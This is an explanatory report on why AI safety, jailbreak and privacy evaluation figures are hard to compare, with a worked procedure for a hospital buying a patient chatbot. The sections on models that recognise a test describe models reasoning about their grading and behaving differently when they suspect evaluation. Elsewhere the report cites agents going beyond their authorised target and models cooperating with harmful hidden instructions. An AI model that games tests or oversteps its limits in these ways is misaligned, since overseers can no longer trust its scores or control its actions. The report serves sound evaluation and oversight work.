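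Repeating each task reduces the number of tasks a tester can cover. With 500 runs, a tester could try 500 tasks once or 100 tasks five times, and covering more tasks gives a more precise average. A single run of each task is reasonable for an initial comparison of two models, but it is not enough for an agent that will act without supervision in a hospital, because the hospital needs to know whether an agent that completes a task once will do so again.

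A single harmful answer or leak may be enough to cause harm. OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test therefore counts the model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of a set number of attempts.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a test with realistic requests and many runs may mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. Researchers look for it in the reasoning that many models write before answering, where a model may write that a request looks like a test. They also look in the model's internal states, since a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

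In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported on an experimental version of OpenAI's o3 model. During reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training, the share of its responses to alignment tests that showed awareness of such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, adds that the share stayed at zero on tests of ability. The model had not trained on alignment tests, so practice on them cannot explain the rise.

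Schoen and Nitishinskaya also counted a broader habit they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. On one impossible coding task, the released o3 did this in 58.3 per cent of samples. In samples of real traffic from OpenAI's models, reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of internal coding conversations and 0.03 per cent of ChatGPT replies. The models and counting methods differ, and the traffic figures include only cases an automated check had flagged. Still, the gap is so large that models clearly reason differently in at least some tests than in ordinary use.

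Developers' documents from 2026 describe similar behaviour in newer models. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 shows significantly more written awareness of being tested than its earlier models, and describes Mythos 5's awareness as significant and not always put into words. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, Mythos Preview's internal states suggested that it was considering whether it was being tested. The model mentioned being tested about 30 per cent more often in writing than Opus 4.6 did, but Anthropic attributed this mostly to more frequent and differently worded refusals.

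Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a method for translating a model's internal states into readable text, which revealed that Opus 4.6 was sometimes aware of being tested without saying so. Live in the Future, a secondary source, reports that the method found this awareness at rates of 26 per cent on a coding benchmark, 16 per cent on a test of destructive coding and under 1 per cent in real conversations. If these figures are right, the model's written remarks are a poor measure of its awareness, because the rate of remarks about being tested was close to zero in all three settings.

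Nobody can rank the models by these numbers, because measures of evaluation awareness, like measures of safety, are not standardised. The 20.6 per cent is the share of responses that show awareness of an alignment test, the 58.3 per cent covers any reasoning about grading or oversight, and the 29 per cent is based on internal states. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses a judge that scores awareness from 0 to 3, where 3 means the model strategically adapts to the test.

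### What awareness does to a score

A simple calculation limits how far awareness could distort a failure rate. Let f be the failure rate in the test and q the share of test requests on which the model recognises the test. In the worst case, recognition prevents every failure. If the remaining requests resemble real ones, the failure rate in service is then

f / (1 − q).

If a model fails on 5 per cent of requests in a test and recognises 29 per cent of them as test requests, its failure rate in service would be at most about 7 per cent. If it recognised half of them, the limit would be 10 per cent. These limits depend on the estimate of how often the model recognises a test, so they would be higher if it also recognised tests without saying so and researchers failed to detect this.

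To measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, researchers suppress that awareness inside the model and repeat the test. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that suppression modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful hidden instructions, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or suspicion of a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real attacker.

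A third explanation is that suppressing awareness also damages the model's ability to refuse. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found the 5,000 units in each model whose activity changed most when the reasoning mentioned a test, and held them at their usual level. This nearly eliminated remarks about being tested. In one open model, QwQ-32B, it also reduced refusals, even in responses that would have contained no such remark. The loss of the remarks explained only 4 to 10 per cent of this fall. Refusals partly recovered when the researchers preserved the units' direct effect on refusal while still suppressing the remarks, and disrupting that effect accounted for about half of the fall. Experiments that suppress awareness may therefore exaggerate how much awareness inflates safety scores.

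A model that recognises a test can also look less safe. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that models are more likely to comply with a request when their reasoning treats it as a test of ability. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open models, of which 24 could distinguish tests from real use better than chance. Changing how a harmful request was framed had a statistically significant effect in 21 of 140 comparisons, and raised compliance by up to 30 points. Chance alone would produce about seven such results at the usual 5% threshold, so the effect is probably real, but most comparisons did not show it.

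GPT-6 Astra's best-known alignment result comes from a test that OpenAI built after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The test measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, says that in what appears to be the same test, Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half of the runs.

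That weakens the evidence, though it does not prove that Astra behaved well only because of the grading. If only half of 100 runs were informative, zero failures could rule out only failure rates above about 6 per cent, rather than 3 per cent. OpenAI now says that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. It also ran a simulation on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The two tests count different things, but a buyer should probably expect an improvement closer to a halving than to a fall from 48 per cent to zero.

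More realistic tests are one remedy. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a tool it developed to simulate realistic deployment environments in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* suggests that a realistic environment may not be enough, because in its tests, models' awareness of being evaluated depended on whether the task was plausible. A hospital could test with real tasks from its own records, with the patients' details changed.

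### Changes after the test

A model may also change after the test. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that tests of a model's answers cannot guarantee that it will stay aligned or keep information private after an update. This does not mean that most updates do harm.

Some ordinary updates can weaken a model's alignment or privacy protections. Bakman and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened alignment, and other work in which models regained unlearned information after training on related material. Zhang and Mireshghallah found that training models on factual questions made them leak more email addresses. A pass therefore applies only to the version tested, and a developer needs to repeat both the alignment and privacy tests after each update. If a hospital fine-tunes a supplier's model on its own notes, the supplier's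 scores do not apply to the new version.

A model's name can refer to more than one version. OpenAI says its current scores for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. The tests change too. Within three weeks of Astra's release, OpenAI had updated some of its alignment tests and published new scores for the model. It had also corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers about health, because of an error in the original set-up. To find out whether an update changed the model, a tester has to run the same version of the test, with the same judge, before and after the update.

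A retest also needs enough requests to detect a change that matters. If an update doubled a model's failure rate on harmful requests from 2 to 4 per cent, each test would need about 560 requests for the difference to be convincing. With 100 requests per test, the tester would see about two failures before the update and about four after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reusing the same requests helps only if the developer has not trained the model on them between the tests.

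## Deciding on deployment when results cannot be compared

Developers have to decide whether to release a model, and buyers such as hospitals and banks have to decide whether to buy it, even when nobody can compare its test results with another model's. Both rely mainly on tests that the developer chose, and the developer usually decides what counts as passing.

### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

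OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities that could lead to severe harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. If a model reaches a level called High in any of them, OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

OpenAI writes the threat models, chooses the tests and sets the scores that suggest a model may have reached a level. It also decides how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and how effective each one must be. An internal group of leaders weighs the evidence, using what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment", and makes a recommendation. Senior management accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

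*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, objects that the framework has very little about the tests or the level of assurance, and so isn't much of a commitment. A reasonable argument for using judgement rather than fixed scores is that a reviewer who finds a fault in a test should be free to disregard its result. But an outsider cannot tell whether the company did so because the test was bad or because the result was inconvenient.

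OpenAI's 2025 framework has a level above High, called Critical, and commits the company to halting development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards. In September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at this level, for cyberattacks, and announced stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI itself set the level, judged that Astra had reached it and decided which safeguards were enough.

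Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is also voluntary. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail, in advance, which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It recommends that developers instead make "a strong argument" for safety, and admits that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

OpenAI and Anthropic set very different thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. One way to reach OpenAI's Critical level is to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that speed for several months. One way to reach Anthropic's threshold is to double the rate of progress compared with a period when AI contributed little to the research. The baselines also differ, but if each company were working at three times its own baseline speed, Anthropic would have met this criterion and OpenAI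 would not have met its own.

A company can give two different answers about the same threshold within days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a financial filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models. A document dated the day before said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both can be true, because one is about a model and the other is about the company's expected progress. A buyer who had read only one of them would get a different impression depending on which it was.

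Outside reviewers may disagree with the developer too. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined part of Anthropic's August risk report with access to internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The thresholds also change, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated ones for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

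Developers also judge their own progress. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks that were "more substantial in aggregate" than those found by all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to report them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company built an automated system, compared it with the bounties and marked the goal complete in October. The system may well be excellent, but another company could not use "more substantial" to measure its own work.

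For a hospital, the largest gap in these policies is that they cover only very large harms, so a model can satisfy either one and still be unfit to advise patients. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If a chatbot told one patient to take a fatal dose, or revealed the diagnoses of a whole ward, the harm would fall far below that threshold. Both companies have other rules for smaller harms.

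### What an auditor would measure against

Laws and official opinions increasingly call for tests or audits, but they mostly do not specify which measure to use. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to document adversarial testing. An auditor could check that the developer ran such tests and kept records. But the Act sets no maximum attack success rate, and no protocol for measuring refusals or leaks is universally accepted.

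Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 provides for a register of AI auditors. A register can help a buyer check who an auditor is, but two registered auditors could still use different requests and different judges. An audit that measures a developer against its own safety framework can show that the developer followed the framework, but not that the framework is adequate.

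OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes one internal process for both the "systemic" risks in the EU Act and the "catastrophic" risks in California's frontier AI law. This is sensible for OpenAI, which would otherwise do much of the work twice. It also means someone checking compliance with either law would start from a process that OpenAI designed.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, says in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through ordinary queries are both insignificant. Regulators have to consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to get the data. If the model isn't anonymous, data protection law can apply to the model itself as well as to its training records.

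This is close to a proper target quantity because it includes a threat model, but it doesn't put a number on "insignificant" or name an attack that every developer must run. An auditor would have to decide whether an attack that does no better than chance on average is enough to call the likelihood insignificant, or whether one identifiable patient makes it significant. A large epsilon would not settle this either.

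A draft US bill sets numerical thresholds for the size of a harm, but evaluators would still have to judge how likely the harm was. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing a report by Politico, describes a power to block a model that poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

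Auditors also need access to the developer's systems, and the terms of that access affect what they can check. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic will give six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk team, but not to users' data, legal material or details of model architecture. Excluding users' data protects privacy but makes it harder for outsiders to check how Anthropic handles that data.

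Anthropic can ask METR to redact some information before publication. METR may disclose that this happened and whether its findings depended much on the missing material. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions in METR's November work make it harder for others to check, but argued that full disclosure would help rivals speed up.

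### Four per cent against nine

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two chatbots for patients (the figures here are invented). Vendor A reports that jailbreaks succeed on 4 per cent of harmful requests when each request is tried once. Vendor B reports 9 per cent, counting a request as a success if any of ten attempts works.

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish a descriptive statement, such as "jailbreaks succeeded on 4 per cent of these requests", from an evaluative one, such as "A is safer". Both vendors' statements may be accurate descriptions, but to conclude that A is safer, the hospital would need to know how the two systems compare on the same quantity.

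It can work out limits for B's single-attempt rate. If every request has the same chance p of success on each independent attempt, then

1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.09,

so p = 1 − 0.91^(1/10), or 0.94 per cent. At the other extreme, jailbreaks always succeed on 9 per cent of requests and never on the rest. Further attempts then add nothing, and the single-attempt rate is also 9 per cent. Any mixture of easy and hard requests gives a rate between these two.

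By the same reasoning, A's best-of-ten rate is between 4 per cent, if the same requests always succeed, and about 34 per cent (1 − 0.96^10), if all requests are equally vulnerable.

| | One attempt | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | 4% (reported) | 4% to 34% |
| Vendor B | 0.94% to 9% | 9% (reported) |

Each reported figure falls inside the other vendor's range, so either system could be the safer one on either measure.

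Now suppose that A's judge catches 90 per cent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 3 per cent of harmless ones. The formula for correcting a judge's errors gives

(0.04 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.011,

or about 1.1 per cent. Nearly three quarters of A's reported successes would then be mistakes by the judge.

A's corrected figure is encouraging but depends heavily on the judge's false positive rate. If that rate were 2 per cent, the corrected figure would be 2.3 per cent, and if it were 4 per cent, the corrected figure would be zero. If A estimated the 3 per cent from 100 harmless answers, three of which the judge flagged, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the false positive rate runs from about 0.6 to 8.5 per cent. The hospital can therefore conclude little more than that A's true rate is probably below about 4 or 5 per cent.

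Applying A's correction to B would also be wrong. If a judge wrongly flags 3 per cent of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one answer in a set of ten harmless ones about 26 per cent of the time. A perfectly safe system would then have a best-of-ten rate of 26 per cent, but B reports only 9 per cent. The hospital has to ask whether B used a stricter judge, whether the judge's errors fall repeatedly on the same requests, or whether B judged only one selected answer out of the ten.

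### An epsilon with no unit

Vendor A adds that it trained its model with differential privacy at an epsilon of 8, but it does not state the privacy unit. If the unit is one patient note and a patient has 20 notes, the epsilon for that patient could be as high as 160. If the unit is a whole patient, the epsilon for each patient is 8, which still allows an attacker, in the worst case, to detect almost everyone whose notes were in the training data.

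The hospital should first ask whose data the guarantee covers. If A trained on other hospitals' notes, the epsilon protects their patients. The privacy of people who type their symptoms into the chatbot depends instead on what A stores, for how long, and whether A trains on it later. For the training data, the hospital would need answers to several more questions:

- What is one unit, and how many units can one person contribute?
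- What is delta?
- Does the guarantee cover pretraining, or only later training on private records?
- Does it include the training runs that A used to choose its settings?
- Did A draw its batches in the way its privacy accounting assumes?
- What did attacks recover from this particular model, including from its least protected records?

The answer to the last question may be the most useful, because models with the same epsilon can leak very different amounts. The results should come from the exact model the hospital is buying. The hospital can also ask whether A adjusted all the model's parameters or only a small added set, because Hu and colleagues found that leakage varied more between models when they adjusted all the parameters.

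Vendor B gives no privacy figure, which is a reason to ask for one but not evidence that its model leaks more than Vendor A's.

### A procedure for the hospital

The hospital cannot make the published figures comparable, but it can produce its own. It should first write down the claim it wants to test, such as "When patients ask for medication advice that our pharmacists would consider dangerous, the chatbot gives it for at most 2 per cent of requests, within ten attempts." This specifies the requests, the number of attempts and who decides what counts as dangerous. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that where a policy defines bad behaviour, the true standard is an expert's ruling on whether an answer violates the policy, which an automated judge only approximates.

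The next step is to run both systems on the same requests, with the same number of attempts and with the filters and hidden instructions that patients would encounter, whatever conditions the vendors used in their own tests. Automated tests suit this purpose. NIST's draft guidance, which lists organisations that deploy AI among its main readers, describes such tests as particularly useful when time, expertise or resources are short.

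Testing two systems on 400 requests, with ten attempts at each, produces 8,000 answers, too many for staff to read. Suppose an automated judge flags 300 of them. Staff could read all 300 to remove the false positives, then read a random 500 of the other 7,700. If they find one harmful answer among the 500, the best estimate is that the judge missed about 15 in total. The 95 per cent interval runs from about one to 85, so the hospital may want staff to read more. Staff should do this separately for each system, because the judge's error rates may differ between them.

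If A fails on 12 of the 400 requests and B on 24, the gap of three percentage points is only just large enough to be convincing. A's failure rate is 3 per cent, with an interval of roughly 2 to 5 per cent. So A is probably the better system, but the test has not shown that it meets the 2 per cent limit, which a hospital that looked only at the ranking would miss.

How a hospital can test for leaks depends on who controls the training. If the hospital trains the model further on its own notes, it can invent 200 extra notes, add a random 100 to the training data and hold back the rest. An attacker then ranks all 200 by how likely each is to have been in the training data. If 18 of the top 20 were, the model is almost certainly leaking, because guessing would do this well less than once in a thousand tries. Some of the invented patients should have rare conditions, because unusual records tend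 to be the easiest to detect. The invented notes should be medically sound, or the model may learn bad medicine.

A hospital that only buys access to a model cannot run this test. It can still add records of invented patients to the files the chatbot searches, then log in as someone who shouldn't see those files and ask about the patients. That tests the hospital's own system, but not what the vendor's model memorised in training.

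The hospital can also limit what the chatbot may do. It might allow the chatbot to explain appointments but not doses, or have a nurse approve each message. It could also lock an account after three suspicious requests, although how much that helps depends on why jailbreaks succeed. If all requests are equally vulnerable, allowing only three attempts cuts B's rate from 9 per cent to 2.8 per cent, but if the 9 per cent comes from requests that always succeed, the limit doesn't lower the rate.

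After launch, the hospital has to watch for failures. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 contains a dangerous answer, and staff read 500 random conversations a month. They would see a dangerous answer in about one month in 20, so the hospital also needs automated flags and an easy way for patients and nurses to report problems. With these checks, more people read what patients wrote in confidence, so the hospital has to trade some privacy for safety.

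Monitoring should also check that the safeguards are switched on. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) states that Anthropic's filters against bioweapons requests were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. A jailbreak test run with the filters on could not have revealed this.

Finally, the contract should require the vendor to announce updates in advance, so that the hospital can repeat the tests before patients use the new version. Under a similar rule of its own, OpenAI treats a significant change in how people can use a model, such as allowing customers to train it further, as a new deployment if the change means the old assessment no longer applies.

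### Costs and limits

Most of the cost is staff time. If each request takes 15 minutes to write and check, 400 requests take 100 hours. If two people each read all 800 answers, at two minutes per answer, that takes another 53 hours. Repeating the reading after monthly updates would take about 640 hours a year, more than a third of a full-time job. A small hospital could share the work with others or choose a vendor that updates less often.

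Automated monitoring costs money too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's own models uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. That system monitors powerful models as they use tools during training and testing, so monitoring a hospital chatbot would probably take less.

The right limit depends on how serious the failures are and on what patients would do without the chatbot, so the hospital cannot use the procedure to determine whether 2 per cent is right. Chouldechova and colleagues make a similar point about medical trials, where a treatment with better survival may not be the better one once side effects, cost and access are considered. If A fails less often but refuses twice as many ordinary questions, the hospital has to decide which matters more.

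Testing cannot find harms that nobody thought to test for, or show what a closed model memorised from the internet. A model might also behave differently during a test because it recognises the test.

### Waiting for standards

One could argue that the hospital should wait for a common standard. Developers now make a similar argument about their most powerful models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law under which government agencies or licensed outsiders test these models and regulators can block a release if the risk is unacceptable (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). OpenAI has proposed that developers show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds (People Matters, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*). Common standards would prevent careless developers from gaining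 an advantage over careful ones.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, among other measures, to set those thresholds. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure usually means a more capable model. It could help determine when a developer needs stronger safeguards, but it can't show whether the safeguards work. It also depends on which text the model has to predict and how the model divides it into tokens, so developers would need to agree on both first.

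Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has already paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up. But this pause is for one company's own safeguards and has delayed training of its next model by at least six weeks, whereas a common standard could take years.

The best argument for waiting is that some harms cannot be undone. Nobody can make a leaked diagnosis private again, and a hospital that has rebuilt its appointments system around a chatbot will find the chatbot hard to remove. Buyers also have the most influence before they sign a contract. If enough of them refused to buy without comparable results, vendors would have a reason to agree on a test.

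But patients would lose whatever help the chatbot could have given in the meantime, and some would ask a public chatbot that no hospital monitors. Even with a standard, the hospital would still have to do most of the work, because it would need to set its own limit and test its own configuration. Developers are also unsure they can provide rigorous evidence soon. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says it wants structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but calls them "an aspirational north star". These arguments might also be as hard to compare with one another as success rates are.

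### Releasing in stages

The opposing view is that people learn more from careful use than from tests before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes different protections for research, internal use and public release. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* gives an example from November 2026, when OpenAI released a model for finding security flaws to a small group of vetted customers and planned to extend access to other approved customers over the following weeks.

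OpenAI's framework gives a good reason for this approach. The company treats any single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do, because users keep finding better ways to draw out those abilities. Testing before release cannot reveal methods that nobody has invented yet.

A hospital could give the chatbot to 50 nurses first, then to one clinic, then to all its patients. If the first stage produces 2,000 conversations and no serious failures, the true rate of such failures is probably below 0.15 per cent. At 100,000 conversations a year, that still allows up to 150 serious failures. Starting with vetted users such as nurses is safer because they are unlikely to try to jailbreak the chatbot, but for the same reason their conversations are poor evidence of how it will respond to people who do.

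Staged release therefore can't replace the tests, but it limits how many people a mistake can hurt before someone notices. It works best when the harm is visible and reversible. If a nurse checks every letter the chatbot drafts, the hospital can begin soon, learn from the corrections and stop if there are too many. Advice on doses that goes straight to patients should wait until the system has met the hospital's limit in a test on the hospital's own requests. Training on patients' notes should wait for the test with invented records, because a slow rollout doesn't help someone whose record is already in the model.
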